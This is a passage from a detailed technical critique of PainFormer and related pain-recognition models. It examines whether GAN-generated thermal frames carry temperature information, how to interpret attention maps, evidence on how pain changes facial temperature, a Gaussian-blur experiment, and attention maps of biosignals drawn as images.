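Here x is a colour frame, y is the matching real thermal frame and z is random noise. G is the generator, D is the discriminator, and E is an average over the training examples. Suppose the discriminator gives a real frame 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The total is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its frame scores 0.6, the total falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02. Training the generator lowers the total, while training the discriminator raises it. Gkikas and Tsiknakis also added a penalty that makes the training more stable.

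The real pairs came from SpeakingFaces, a collection of colour and thermal images of 142 volunteers. The generator could learn from these which parts of a face are usually warm, but it had no examples of how pain changes that pattern. If the volunteers' faces were generally warm around the eyes and mouth, the generator would tend to make those areas bright on any new face, whether or not the person was in pain.

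The training objective doesn't strictly require correct temperatures, even for the SpeakingFaces volunteers. It rewards frames that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, and it has no term for the temperature difference between a generated frame and the real one. The discriminator also processes each pixel separately, so it can detect a brightness that rarely occurs with a particular skin colour but can't easily detect a warm patch in the wrong place.

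Gkikas and Tsiknakis judged the generated frames by how well a model could recognise pain from them, and did not report comparing the frames with measured temperatures. They could not have done so for BioVid, which has no thermal recordings.

Suppose a volunteer's cheeks warm by half a degree during a painful stimulus without changing colour. A thermal camera could record the change, but the generator would receive the same colour frame as before and so produce the same thermal frame, apart from random noise.

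If the cheeks also become redder, the result could be different. Gkikas mentions slight colour changes under stress that video can capture, and the generator might have learned that redder skin tends to be warmer. The brightness of a synthetic frame could then partly follow blood flow. But it could equally follow a change in the lighting, and in both cases the evidence was already in the colour video.

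### The limit on what a generated frame can contain

Information theory makes this last point exact. The mutual information between pain and a frame, written I(pain; frame), measures how much seeing the frame reduces uncertainty about the pain label. When half the clips are painful, the uncertainty starts at one bit, so the mutual information lies between 0 and 1. A result called the data-processing inequality sets a limit for the generated frame:

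I(pain; thermal) ≤ I(pain; colour)

The proof is short. The total information in a colour frame and its thermal version is the same whichever one comes first:

I(pain; colour) + I(pain; thermal | colour) = I(pain; thermal) + I(pain; colour | thermal)

The second term on the left is the information about pain that the thermal frame adds to the colour frame. It is zero because the generator uses only the colour frame and random noise unrelated to pain. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(pain; thermal) can't exceed I(pain; colour). The same argument applies to the depth frames and to whole clips.

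Gkikas and Tsiknakis located the face in the colour frame and then applied the same crop to the finished thermal frame. The generator may therefore have used parts of the picture just outside the crop, so the limit applies to the full colour frame it received.

A model could still do as well or better on thermal frames, because the inequality limits how much information the frames contain, not how much of it a model uses. PainFormer's accuracy of 76.29% on colour video means that its answers contained at least 0.21 bits of information about the pain label, compared with at least 0.14 bits for thermal video. Both kinds of video may contain much more, and a different version of a picture can make some of that information easier to learn.

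Suppose volunteers sat under different lights. A model trained on colour frames has to learn to ignore these differences, which is hard with only 86 people. If the generator produces similar-looking thermal faces under any light, it removes information about the lighting but makes mouth shapes easier to compare. The generator also adds general information about faces learned from SpeakingFaces. Its weights are the same for every BioVid clip, so they can't indicate which clips show pain, but they can help a later model make better use of the picture.

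This may be why Gkikas and Tsiknakis found that thermal frames worked about as well as colour in their earlier system. The best results were 70.69% for synthetic thermal frames and 70.26% for colour, a difference of 15 clips out of 3,480. They had expected the synthetic frames to do worse and suspected that temperature information had compensated. They tested this by blurring both kinds of video. With PainFormer, colour was ahead by almost five points, or about 165 clips, so any advantage of thermal frames seems to depend on the model.

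Among the results Gkikas collected for comparison, one earlier model showed a larger gain from processing the same video. It reached 77.50% on BioVid from video alone and 88.10% when it also received a heart rate estimate derived from that video. Supplying the estimate separately apparently made a large difference, even though all its information about a clip was already in the footage.

PainFormer's combined results also fit this account. Adding thermal decisions to those from colour reduced accuracy from 76.29% to 75.66%. Using all three kinds of video raised it to 76.55%, nine more correct clips than colour alone. Thermal and depth together scored 1.35 points more than depth alone, which could happen if the two models made different mistakes about the same underlying picture. In Gkikas and Tsiknakis's earlier system, combining colour and thermal gave 69.50% after 300 rounds of training,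 less than either gave alone after 300 rounds, and reached 71.03% only after 500.

The thermal frames may still be useful. Video that hides a person's identity could protect privacy even if it contains less information about pain, and Gkikas gives privacy as one reason to use the frames. But better accuracy from synthetic thermal video would not be evidence that the model had access to skin temperature.

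### Attention learned without pain labels

PainFormer's maps would be poor evidence about pain even if the frames came from a real thermal camera. If someone randomly shuffled all the "pain" and "no pain" labels in BioVid and trained the Embedding-Mixer again, the new system should do no better than guessing. Its attention maps would still be identical to the published ones, because the encoder and the frames would be the same.

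The maps therefore can't show what PainFormer learned about pain. Everything it learned from pain labels is in the Embedding-Mixer, whose output might depend heavily on the features the encoder extracts from the eyes, or not at all.

The encoder learned to identify people from thermal images. One of its 14 training tasks used about 760,000 real thermal frames from SpeakingFaces, with a class for each of the 142 volunteers. Attention around the eyes and mouth would make sense for this task. Glasses look dark to a thermal camera because they block much of the heat from the skin behind them, and beards and mouth shape also differ between people. The generator had learned to imitate thermal frames from the same collection, so its output probably resembled images in which the encoder could already detect such differences.

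The encoder might still respond to brightness itself, because bright patches and sharp contrasts are easy to detect in any image. It might also respond to expressions, which it learned from the emotion tasks. The published map fits all of these explanations.

Recognising the person can't fully explain the 71.55% accuracy, though, because identity alone doesn't help with BioVid's balanced classes. The 160 numbers for each frame must also include something that changes with the stimulus. The encoder may have given the eyes a high weight because they help to identify people, and also passed on evidence of tightening eyelids. But the map would look the same if the useful evidence came from another part of the face.

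An older model in Gkikas's thesis gives some idea of how much of a pain map can come from earlier training. Gkikas mapped the attention of the model's encoder after each of three training stages. After training only on face recognition, the encoder's attention already covered the cheekbones, cheeks, nose, mouth and chin. Training on emotions sharpened the highlighted areas, and training on BioVid then weakened attention on less relevant regions. Gkikas takes this sequence as evidence that the model adjusts its focus to expressions of pain.

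The change after BioVid training is better evidence than anything in PainFormer's maps, because the pain labels could have caused it. But he describes the change without measuring it. The older model's first map also weakens his interpretation of PainFormer's colour frame, where he treats attention to the chin as a sign that the model has found an expression of pain. The chin already stood out in that first map, when the encoder had learned only to recognise people.

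The emotion training probably helped, since it raised the older model's accuracy on the two-class BioVid task from 72.56% to 74.25%. So an encoder doesn't need pain labels to provide useful features, and PainFormer's results show that this approach works well. But the encoder's attention is not a record of how the whole system recognises pain.

The choice of frames also limits what the maps can show. Gkikas presents examples from single frames and does not compare them with painless frames of the same person. If the area around the eyes were equally bright and highlighted while a volunteer rested at 32°C, the map would show that the encoder tends to highlight that area whether or not the person is in pain. If the highlighting instead grew as the pain began, the map would at least show a change that needs explaining.

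### The edges of the depth frame

The small amount of attention at the lower left and right of the depth frame is harder to explain. Gkikas suggests that the encoder responds to parts of the body other than the face. This is plausible because a crop around the face often includes the neck or the tops of the shoulders, and these stand out from the background in a depth image. People also raise their shoulders or turn away when something hurts.

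Head movement could produce useful information in the same places. Gkikas and Tsiknakis ran the face detector on individual frames, so the crop followed the face. If PainFormer's frames were prepared the same way, a volunteer who turned or leaned would stay near the centre of the picture while the shoulders and background shifted at its edges. The Embedding-Mixer could compare those edges across the 138 frames. It might then be detecting pain, or just startle at a sudden stimulus.

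Other explanations are unrelated to the stimulus. Hair, clothing and shoulder width help identify people, which was the encoder's main task. Vision transformers often give high weights to background patches with little useful information, especially near the edges of an image. Many networks also add a border of zeros around the image before reducing its resolution, which can make the outermost cells behave differently from the rest.

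Brief attention to two corners of one frame doesn't show which explanation is right. The artefact explanations would be more likely if the same corners stood out in blank images or in depth frames with the shoulders removed. Gkikas's explanation would be more likely if the attention moved with the shoulders.

The attention across the eyes is easier to explain, but it is little evidence of pain. Everyone's eye sockets are set back from the brow and nose, so this part of the face always has large differences in depth. Lowering the brow moves the skin by a few millimetres at most, and Depth Anything has to estimate even that from an ordinary picture. High attention weights on an uneven part of the face do not show that the encoder has a nuanced understanding of depth. To support that claim, Gkikas would need to show that the encoder's output changes appropriately when the depth changes.

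### What the maps do support

In the colour and thermal frames, the encoder's last stage gave the highest weights to parts of the face and not to the wall behind it. The highlighted areas also differed between colour, thermal and depth. If the three frames show the same face in the same position, the encoder must have responded to how each kind of image looks rather than simply weighting the same places in every picture.

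PainFormer's encoder may plausibly have responded to brightness in the thermal frame, and the map is a good reason to investigate this. But the frame is synthetic, so its pixel values are a network's estimate of what a thermal camera would have recorded. To show that PainFormer uses temperature as a sign of pain, researchers would also need to show that the estimated temperatures change with pain in the BioVid videos and that the Embedding-Mixer's predictions depend on those changes.

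## Whether temperature carries information about pain in these videos

Pain can change the temperature of the face, but it is much less clear that a pain-recognition model could use this change. Studies disagree about which areas warm and which cool, and few of them separate pain from fear or surprise. PainFormer also uses synthetic frames, which may not carry temperature information. The main evidence that such frames do is an experiment with blurred video, and its result has several other explanations.

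### How pain could warm or cool the skin

Facial skin gets much of its heat from blood. Pain activates the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for danger and controls the width of small blood vessels. The skin cools when its vessels narrow, because less warm blood reaches it, and warms when they widen. Evaporating sweat also cools the skin. Working muscles produce heat, and Gkikas and Tsiknakis cite evidence that contracting facial muscles pass some of it to the skin. A grimace could therefore warm the face slightly even if pain had no effect on blood flow.

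A thermal camera detects the radiation that the skin gives off. Ordun, Raff and Purushotham (2020), in *The Use of AI for Thermal Emotion Recognition*, give the physical law behind it:

W = εσT⁴

W is the power radiated by each unit of area, T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant. The emissivity ε describes how well a surface radiates, and for skin it is about 0.98 to 0.99. Warming the skin from 34°C to 34.5°C increases its radiation by only about 0.65%. Good cameras can detect differences of 0.05°C, so sensitivity doesn't usually limit the measurement.

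Facial temperature may change too slowly to show up in a BioVid clip, which lasts only 5.5 seconds. Ordun and colleagues review a study in which the tip of the nose began to change temperature as early as ten seconds after a distressing event and stayed changed for another 20 to 30 seconds. In another experiment they describe, volunteers heard a sudden gunshot, and the thermal response came only two seconds after the skin conductance response. Skin conductance usually takes one to three seconds to react, so a thermal response that fast would begin three to five seconds after the stimulus and might barely appear before a BioVid clip ends.

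A slower temperature response would come after the clip, during the recovery phase or even the next stimulus. Since BioVid's stimuli came in random order, leftover warmth would be about as likely to appear in a painless clip as in a painful one, which would make temperature less useful to a model. MIntPAIN could have the same problem. Haque and colleagues left 15 to 20 seconds between electrical stimuli and recorded clips of one to ten seconds, so warmth from one stimulus could remain when the next began.

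### Measurements during needles and tooth extractions

Gkikas and Tsiknakis cite *Thermal camera as a pain monitor* (Erel and Özkan, 2017) as their evidence that the face warms during pain. Erel and Özkan took three thermal images of each of 30 healthy adults at a blood collection unit, about five minutes before a needle puncture, five seconds after the needle went in, and 15 seconds after it came out. The average temperature of the face rose by 1.80% between the first and second images, then fell by 1.39%, ending slightly higher than at the start. The readings were around 40°C, so the rise was about 0.7°C.

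Those readings may be too high. Erel and Özkan excluded anyone with a temperature above 37°C, yet their chart shows faces at roughly 39°C to 41°C. A calibration error seems more likely than their suggestion that the camera was recording true core temperature, because a healthy person's core is not that hot. A constant error would cancel out in a comparison of two images of the same person, so the rise could still be real.

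The lack of a control group matters more. Nobody went through the same routine with a harmless touch instead of the needle, so the experiment can't separate pain from nervousness about needles. The warming could even have begun before the puncture, during the five minutes volunteers waited after the first image. The quick fall in temperature after the needle came out suggests a response to something brief, but relief could cause the same fall as the end of pain.

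Erel and Özkan measured temperature along a line between the pupils and a line running down to each corner of the mouth. These lines are close to the areas that PainFormer's attention map highlighted in the thermal frame, but this does little to support the idea that the model had found a pain-related change in temperature, because the warming in the experiment was nearly uniform. It was 2.20% between the pupils, 1.63% and 1.80% beside the mouth, and 1.80% for the whole face. A change like that would brighten the entire face and would hardly make the eyes and mouth stand out.

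Kolosovas-Machuca, Martínez-Jiménez and colleagues (2016) found a much larger change in *Pain Measurement through Temperature Changes in Children Undergoing Dental Extractions*. They measured the temperature at the inner corner of the right eye in 18 children who were having a milk tooth removed, taking readings about a minute apart. The average rose by 4.07°C, from 32.16°C at the start to 36.23°C at the moment of extraction. Heart rate rose by 18 beats per minute, but the children whose eyes were warmest did not tend to have the highest heart rates.

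Pain probably didn't cause all of this change. The children had received a local anaesthetic, and their temperature had already risen while the dentist was giving it. The standard deviation of the readings also fell from 1.46°C to 0.59°C, which could happen if the children arrived with faces cooled to different degrees and then warmed up indoors. Kolosovas-Machuca and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group, they can't tell how much of the change came from anxiety.

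Other stressful or emotionally arousing situations have mixed effects on facial temperature. In *Effect of Facial Skin Temperature on the Perception of Anxiety*, nursing students' faces were cooler after a simulated cardiac arrest than before it, and the nose changed more than the cheekbones or forehead. But Ordun and colleagues cite an experiment in which emotionally arousing pictures warmed the tip of the nose. According to *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, earlier studies found that sudden noises warmed the forehead, cooled the cheeks and nose, and warmed the area around the eyes, though not always.

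Rustemeyer, Radtke and Bremerich (2007), in *Thermography and thermoregulation of the face*, applied cold near the ear lobe in 26 healthy people, measured 32 points on each face with a contact sensor, and found no warming. The cold may not have hurt, so the result doesn't contradict the needle experiment.

A model could use temperature even if regions of the face change in different directions. For example, it could learn that a cool nose and warm eyelids go together in pain. But startled people may show the same pattern, and training on BioVid's painless clips doesn't teach a model to tell pain from startle.

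### Other influences on a thermal image

*Classification of factors influencing the use of infrared thermography in humans* (Fernández-Cuevas et al., 2015) sorts the influences on skin temperature into environmental, individual and technical factors, and describes their number as "tremendously large". Many of these could change skin temperature as much as the needle experiment did. Rustemeyer and colleagues found that facial temperature varied by an average of 0.7°C over a day, about the same as the rise Erel and Özkan measured.

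Room temperature can also affect facial temperature. *Thermal Infrared Imaging to Evaluate Emotional Competences in Nursing Students* reports room temperatures from 18.7°C to 24.4°C across sessions, although the plan was to keep the temperature constant. Whether the students' faces warmed or cooled also depended on the phase of the experiment. They cooled during the settling-in phase of the anger and fear sessions, but warmed during the video for every emotion.

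Fever and exercise also warm the face. Ordun and colleagues add humidity, alcohol, caffeine, lack of sleep, glasses and an open mouth to the list. Exhaled air warms the skin around the nostrils, so a volunteer who holds their breath when the pain begins will change the thermal image there without any change in blood flow.

Most of these factors stay the same throughout a session, so by themselves they can't explain a good score on BioVid's balanced two-class task. They could still cause false alarms if a hospital used the model on patients.

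Many thermal cameras add errors of their own because they have uncooled sensors, whose readings drift as the camera's temperature changes. Ordun and colleagues also point out that nobody has established how much images of the same face can differ between sensors.

Automatic scaling can distort the image more than drift does. Many cameras make the coldest point in each frame black and the hottest white, then spread the other temperatures between them. Suppose a wall at 22°C is black (0), the corner of an eye at 36°C is white (255), and a cheek is at 34°C. The cheek's brightness is 255 × 12/14, or about 219. If the whole face warms by 1°C, the cheek's brightness becomes 255 × 13/15, or 221, so the warming barely shows. If instead the face stays at its original temperature and a lamp at 50°C comes into view, the cheek's brightness drops to 109. A model trained on such images could learn which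 parts of a face are warmer than others, but not reliably whether the whole face has warmed.

### Pain models trained on real thermal video

Thermal video also shows facial movement. *Development of a "Thermal-Associated Pain Index" score using infrared-thermography* (2017) combines facial expressions, tears and sweat visible in infrared recordings into a single score, which correlated with patients' own pain ratings and detected more than 75% of pain. A model can therefore recognize pain in thermal video without relying on changes in skin temperature.

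*Spatiotemporal Analysis of RGB-D-T Facial Images for Multimodal Pain Level Recognition* (Irani, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2015) was among the first studies to combine colour, depth and thermal video of faces in pain. The pain came from pressure on the shoulders of healthy volunteers. The study's features measured change across space and time, so moving eyebrows could contribute to the thermal result as easily as warming skin.

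The best-known figures come from MIntPAIN, where models chose among five classes: no pain and four levels of stimulation. Haque and colleagues' network reached 18.33% accuracy on thermal images and 18.55% on colour, while random guessing gives 20%. Combining the different kinds of image raised accuracy to 30.77%. Gkikas and Tsiknakis see a parallel with their own work, in which synthetic thermal and colour video also gave similar results. They note that the thermal and colour scores on MIntPAIN were both below chance. This undermines the parallel, because two models that have learned nothing will have similar scores whatever their images contain.

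The combined result doesn't show that temperature helped either. Haque and colleagues' best system received colour, depth and thermal images together, so the improvement could have come from any of them, or from a network that was easier to train. The 30.77% score may also be well below what a program would get by always answering "no pain", since half of MIntPAIN's recordings are painless.

The thermal images may still have contained information about pain, despite these weak results. The network that scored 18.33% judged each frame separately, so it could not compare a face with the same face a moment earlier. If pain changes facial temperature by half a degree, and people's normal facial temperatures differ by more than that, the change would be very hard to detect from a single frame.

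Islamadina, Saddami and colleagues (2024) report a far higher figure from the same dataset in *Learning Rate Analysis for Pain Recognition Through Viola-Jones and Deep Learning Methods*. They trained networks on 5,000 thermal images from MIntPAIN and tested them on 1,600 others. The best network classified 81.1% of the test images correctly into the five levels, after reaching 99.6% on the validation images used during development. But they do not report keeping the people in the test images out of the training set. MIntPAIN's clips average about 20 frames, so near-duplicates across the two sets could have inflated the score, as in Barua and colleagues' experiment. Until someone repeats the test on new people, the 81.1% is not good evidence that thermal images reveal pain.

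Pantophlet (2023), in *Vision Transformers for Pain Recognition on Thermal Image Frames*, compared models that receive single thermal images with models that receive sequences. The best result, 60.5%, came from sequences showing the whole image. For single images, selected regions of the face worked better than the full frame. The models also overfitted easily, learning details of the training examples that did not help with new ones. Temperature changes during pain could explain the advantage of sequences, but so could people's movement.

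The most recent paper, *ReMiX-MAE* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained a model on matching colour, thermal and depth recordings of faces from a collection unrelated to pain. The model had to fill in hidden parts of the recordings, including whole channels. It could then reconstruct thermal and depth channels for patients filmed only with a phone.

The patients had chronic pain linked to the sympathetic nervous system, and they rated their pain after each one-minute recording, made before or after an injection. They are well suited to testing temperature because their pain involves the nerves that control blood flow to the skin, and their faces showed little of it. The correlation between average PSPI score and pain rating was about −0.07.

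| Grades of pain | Accuracy from colour alone | Accuracy with reconstructed thermal and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| Four | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Five | 23.7% | 25.5% |

Bi and colleagues say the reconstructed channels further improve performance on the five-grade task, but the gain is only 1.8 points, and the confidence intervals on the two scores are ±4.7 and ±6.2 points. Both scores are also low. Always choosing the most common grade would be right for 16 of the 64 videos, or 25%.

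Training on real thermal video may still have helped. A comparable model trained only on colour reached 19.0% on five grades, compared with 23.7% for the new model when given only colour. Learning how the three kinds of image relate could make a model better at interpreting faces. But like PainFormer's synthetic frames, the reconstructed channels can't reveal a temperature change that didn't affect the phone video. To find out whether temperature helps with these patients, researchers would have to film them with a thermal camera.

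### The blurring experiment

Gkikas and Tsiknakis make the most direct argument that synthetic thermal frames contain useful temperature information. They were surprised that these frames had worked as well as colour frames, and reasoned that blurring would hide facial expressions but leave temperature visible. If the thermal frames then did better than the colour frames, temperature would be the likely reason.

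The researchers applied increasing amounts of Gaussian blur to both kinds of BioVid video. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, in which nearby pixels count most. The square of surrounding pixels, called the kernel, ranged from 0 (no blur) to 191 pixels across. In every condition, they trained a model for 100 rounds to tell the strongest pain from no pain.

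| Kernel size | Synthetic thermal | Colour | Thermal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.05% | 67.47% | 0.58 points |
| 41 | 67.10% | 66.61% | 0.49 points |
| 91 | 66.93% | 64.80% | 2.13 points |
| 191 | 66.24% | 60.34% | 5.90 points |

Accuracy fell by 1.81 points on thermal video and 7.13 points on colour video between no blur and the heaviest blur. Gkikas and Tsiknakis concluded that the facial temperature represented in the thermal frames "remains intact or minimally influenced". They also plotted the numbers their model extracted from the blurred videos. The plotted points for thermal video were more evenly spread than those for colour, which they took as a sign that the classes might be easier to separate, though they acknowledged that the separation wasn't clear.

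The largest gap, 5.90 points, is unlikely to be due to chance. Each accuracy comes from 3,480 clips, so the gap represents about 205 clips. If the clips were independent, the standard error of each accuracy p would be √(p(1 − p)/3,480), or about 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.15 points, about a fifth of the gap.

The clips aren't independent, though, because they come from 87 people with 40 clips each, and some people are easier to classify than others. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 39r), where r is the correlation between results for clips of the same person. The standard error of the difference rises to about 2.0 points if r is 0.05 and about 2.5 if r is 0.1. The gap between the models is still more than twice the larger figure. Because both models classified the same clips, the standard error should be somewhat smaller than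 these estimates.

The smaller differences could be noise, including the 1.81-point fall in thermal accuracy. The thermal lead was only 20 clips with no blur and 17 at kernel size 41. Training the same model twice can also give slightly different results, and the published figures don't show how much. The main evidence is the large gap at the heaviest blur, supported by a smaller gap in the same direction at kernel size 91.

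### What the blur removes

The strength of a Gaussian blur depends on its standard deviation, σ, which determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. Gkikas and Tsiknakis give only the kernel size, k. If they used the default setting of OpenCV, a common image-processing library, then:

σ = 0.3 × ((k − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8

For k = 191, this gives 0.3 × 94 + 0.8 = 29 pixels, which is a very heavy blur on a face image 224 pixels wide. If the image shows 15 centimetres of face across its width, 29 pixels is about two centimetres.

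The effect depends on the size of the detail. For a pattern of light and dark stripes that repeats every L pixels, the blur leaves this fraction of the contrast:

exp(−2π²σ²/L²)

With σ = 29, stripes that repeat every 56 pixels keep 0.5% of their contrast, stripes that repeat every 112 pixels keep 27%, and a single light-to-dark cycle across the whole face keeps 72%. The outline of an eyelid would disappear, but a difference in brightness between the upper and lower face would remain.

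The blur spreads brightness around without removing it, so some effects of a small movement remain. Suppose an open eye covers an area 45 pixels wide and 15 high, and closing it brightens that area by 50 levels out of 255. After the blur, the centre of the area would still be about five levels brighter, with a fainter change around it. A person wouldn't notice this difference, but a network can learn from it if it occurs consistently.

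The colour results confirm that the blurring left some information other than synthetic temperature. Under the heaviest blur, accuracy on colour video was still 60.34%, more than ten points above guessing. If blurring had removed everything except temperature, this accuracy should have fallen close to 50%, unless changes in skin colour were enough to keep it higher. So the experiment did not isolate temperature as its design required.

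### Other ways to explain the gap

One possible explanation is that the blur came after the generator had converted sharp colour frames into thermal frames. The generator could therefore use the full detail of the eyelids and lips, and it may have turned small movements into broad changes in brightness that a blur can't remove.

The generator shrinks the colour frame with two layers and then processes it with nine blocks of two layers each. If each shrinking layer halves the resolution and the blocks use ordinary 3 by 3 filters, a detail in the colour frame can affect the thermal frame more than 70 pixels away in every direction. The frame is only 256 pixels wide, so a closing eye could brighten or darken much of a cheek in the thermal frame.

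An open mouth is an even better candidate. It exposes warm tissue, and the SpeakingFaces volunteers who supplied the training images were talking in many of them, so the generator had many examples from which to learn that open mouths look different in thermal images. If it then brightened the mouths of BioVid volunteers who opened them in pain, the classifier would receive a large bright patch produced by an expression. Prajod, Huber and André's heat maps particularly highlighted the mouth for a model trained on BioVid, so mouth opening may well be useful for recognizing pain in that dataset.

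Lighting could produce the same gap even if expressions and temperature contributed nothing. A heavily blurred colour frame shows little more than broad patches of skin, hair and background, and their brightness varies with the lighting and the person's complexion. If the generator evens out this variation, the thermal model would have an easier task after blurring.

The second network receives the whole clip, so it can also detect movement, such as a blurred face tilting or a dark patch of hair shifting between frames. This would help with both kinds of video, but it could help more with thermal video if the face contrasts more strongly with its surroundings there.

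Gkikas and Tsiknakis's explanation is still possible if skin reddens during a painful stimulus and the generator makes redder skin brighter. This cue would remain after blurring because it covers a large area. But broad changes in redness should remain in the blurred colour video too, so the explanation also requires that the generator made the cue easier to use than it was in the colour video.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

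The simplest control is to reverse the order by blurring the colour frames before converting them to thermal. The generator would have to be retrained on blurred pictures, because it has never processed any. If accuracy stayed near 66%, the useful information must have been in broad areas of colour, which would favour skin redness or the removal of lighting differences as the explanation. If it fell to around 60%, the generator had probably been using fine details such as eyelids and lips.

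A second control would give a classifier only the average brightness of the face in each frame, or 138 numbers per clip. Blurring leaves this average almost unchanged. If the classifier performed as well as the blurred thermal model, overall brightness would be enough to explain the result, and researchers could check whether brightness rose when the skin reddened or when the mouth opened. If the classifier did no better than guessing, the useful information would have to be in the pattern across the face or in its movement.

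Researchers could also replace the thermal frames with pictures that contain no temperature information. For example, a program could paint the skin, eyes, lips, hair and inside of the mouth in fixed shades of grey. These pictures would show expressions without the effects of lighting, but the skin would be the same shade at 33°C and 37°C. If they resisted blurring as well as the synthetic thermal pictures did, resistance to blurring could no longer count as evidence of temperature information.

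None of these controls can show that the synthetic frames have the right temperatures. Researchers could test that with MIntPAIN, whose colour and thermal cameras filmed the same faces at the same time, by running the generator on the colour frames and comparing its output with the real thermal frames. They would need to compare changes within each person, because a generator that had learned only the typical warm and cool areas of a face would match well on average but miss every change during pain. The two cameras' images align only approximately, so comparing averages over regions would be safer than comparing individual pixels.

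Settling whether temperature itself is a pain cue would take new recordings. These should continue for at least 40 seconds after each stimulus to capture the slower temperature changes at the nose, and they should use a fixed temperature scale with a reference object of known temperature in view. Some trials should replace the painful stimulus with a loud noise, and others with a warning of pain that doesn't come. If a model trained on these recordings could still identify the painful trials in new people from smoothed skin temperature alone, then skin temperature would contain a signal of pain that fear and surprise don't produce.

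## What maps of heart, muscle, skin and brain signals show

The nerves that widen and narrow blood vessels in the face also control sweating and help set the heart rate. Sensors can record these changes directly, without a generated thermal image. On BioVid, skin conductance gives much higher accuracy than face video. Gkikas and colleagues published PainFormer's attention maps for signals from the heart, a muscle, the skin and the brain. These maps are more complicated to interpret because PainFormer processes pictures of the signals rather than the signals themselves.

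### Signals as numbers and as pictures

BioVid's recordings contain 512 sensor readings per second, or 2,816 for each 5.5-second clip, and many networks take this series of numbers directly. A vision model needs an image, so researchers first draw the signal. The simplest drawing is a waveform, a curve that shows the signal's value over time. A spectrogram also has time on the horizontal axis, but its vertical axis shows frequency, and colour usually shows the power of each frequency at that moment. Some spectrograms show phase instead, or how far each frequency is through its cycle.

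Gkikas and colleagues drew BioVid's signals in all these ways, as 224 × 224 pixel images. Accuracy in distinguishing the strongest pain from no pain depended on the drawing style.

| Signal | Waveform | Power spectrogram | Best phase spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (ECG) | 73.36% | 75.49% | 72.70% |
| Muscle (EMG) | 72.07% | 72.10% | 69.37% |
| Skin conductance | 88.99% | 73.96% | 76.41% |

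Combining the waveform and the power spectrogram raised EMG accuracy to 72.84%, its highest. Drawing the same skin conductance recordings differently changed accuracy by 15 points.

*Tiny-BioMoE* (Gkikas, Kyprakis and Tsiknakis, 2025) found an even larger effect of drawing style on AI4Pain's three grades of pain. The model did no better than guessing (33.33%) when breathing was drawn as a waveform, but reached 73.53% when it was drawn as a scalogram, a relative of the spectrogram. The scalogram also beat the waveform for skin conductance, so waveforms aren't always the best choice for that signal. The exact gaps between styles are doubtful because these figures come from only 12 validation volunteers, and the study's best combination of signals and drawings fell from 82.41% on them to 54.89% on the 12 test volunteers.

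### What a drawing adds

A waveform image is mostly blank: a line three pixels thick running straight across it covers 672 of its 50,176 pixels, or 1.3%. Vision transformers often assign high attention weights to uninformative background, and a waveform image has far more background than a cropped face. The map's resolution also matters. If PainFormer's map has seven columns, as its design suggests, each column covers 0.79 seconds, or about one heartbeat.

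The vertical scale can change what a signal appears to show. If one person's skin conductance rises from 5 to 8 microsiemens and another's from 5 to 5.05, the two plots can look identical when a program stretches each curve to fill the image. On a fixed scale from 0 to 20, the first rise is 34 pixels high and the second is about half a pixel. Without the scale, a reader can't tell whether a highlighted peak marks a large rise or a tiny one, and the description of PainFormer's plots doesn't give it.

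Standard techniques for training on photographs can also change the meaning of a drawn signal. *Multi-Representation Diagrams for Pain Recognition* randomly changed the contrast, colour and geometry of its skin-conductance pictures during training. A face tilted by five degrees is still the same face, but a flat trace tilted that much rises or falls by 20 pixels across the picture, which looks like a change in sweating.

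One curve in the same paper does not represent time. The researchers calculated 98 features of each recording, such as the number of peaks and the average slope, and plotted them side by side as a line. This picture gave the best accuracy of any single drawing, 74.84%, compared with 59.73% for the raw signal. It may be a good way to supply the features, but their order is arbitrary. A "peak" in the line is just a large number between two smaller ones, and listing the features in a different order would produce different peaks.

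In *Twins-PainViT*, Gkikas and Tsiknakis (2024) used one network to turn face video and brain signals into embeddings, then drew the embeddings as two curves in an image for a second network. Some of the second network's attention maps highlighted the video curve, some the brain curve and some both. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses the input as a whole, but they did not test whether the highlighted parts affected the prediction. The highlighted parts also can't be traced to a location on the face or a moment in the recording.

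### One heartbeat and one muscle burst

On an ECG, each heartbeat has a tall narrow spike called the R peak, followed by a broader bump called the T wave. PainFormer's attention fell mainly on one R peak in the centre of the trace. It also fell on T waves, especially those early in the recording and those after the central peak.

The most obvious sign of pain in an ECG is a change in heart rate, which changes the gaps between R peaks. At 70 beats per minute the gap is 0.86 seconds, or 35 pixels in the image. At 75 it is 0.80 seconds, or 33 pixels. To detect the difference, a model has to compare the positions of at least two peaks, and high attention on one peak doesn't show that it did. The model could still be using heart rate, because PainFormer's early layers include Fourier transforms, which respond to repeating patterns such as evenly spaced peaks. These layers have no attention weights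 to map.

It's also odd that only one R peak stood out, because a 5.5-second clip contains about seven, all much alike. If the encoder responded to the shape of an R peak, the others should have been bright too. The peak's position in the image may have mattered more, perhaps because most of the encoder's training pictures were faces, which are usually in the middle of the frame.

The attention to T waves isn't specific to pain either. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) scored the parts of an ECG by how much they helped a model recognise physical exertion, and the P and T waves scored highest.

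The ECG map also comes from the less accurate version of the model, which used a waveform and reached 73.36%. The version that used a power spectrogram, which has no R peak to highlight, reached 75.49%. An earlier model that used only heart rate reached 67.04%, so PainFormer may have used something else in the trace, possibly the shape of the beats or muscle activity that the ECG electrodes picked up when the volunteer flinched.

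The EMG map is the most informative of the four because it is unexpected. BioVid's EMG comes from the trapezius, a shoulder muscle. PainFormer's attention was stronger at the beginning and middle of the recording than during a later burst of muscle contraction. A burst is the clearest event an EMG can contain, so PainFormer's attention doesn't simply follow the largest swings in the signal.

Gkikas and colleagues suggest that the encoder's earlier training on the Silent-EMG dataset might be responsible. That dataset does have little to do with shoulder pain. According to Gkikas and Tsiknakis, all of it came from one person, and the task was to identify which muscle site, such as the throat or the middle of the jaw, a signal came from. But the encoder trained on spectrograms of these signals, not waveforms. A burst looks quite different in a spectrogram, so it isn't obvious how what the encoder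 learned from them would carry over to waveforms.

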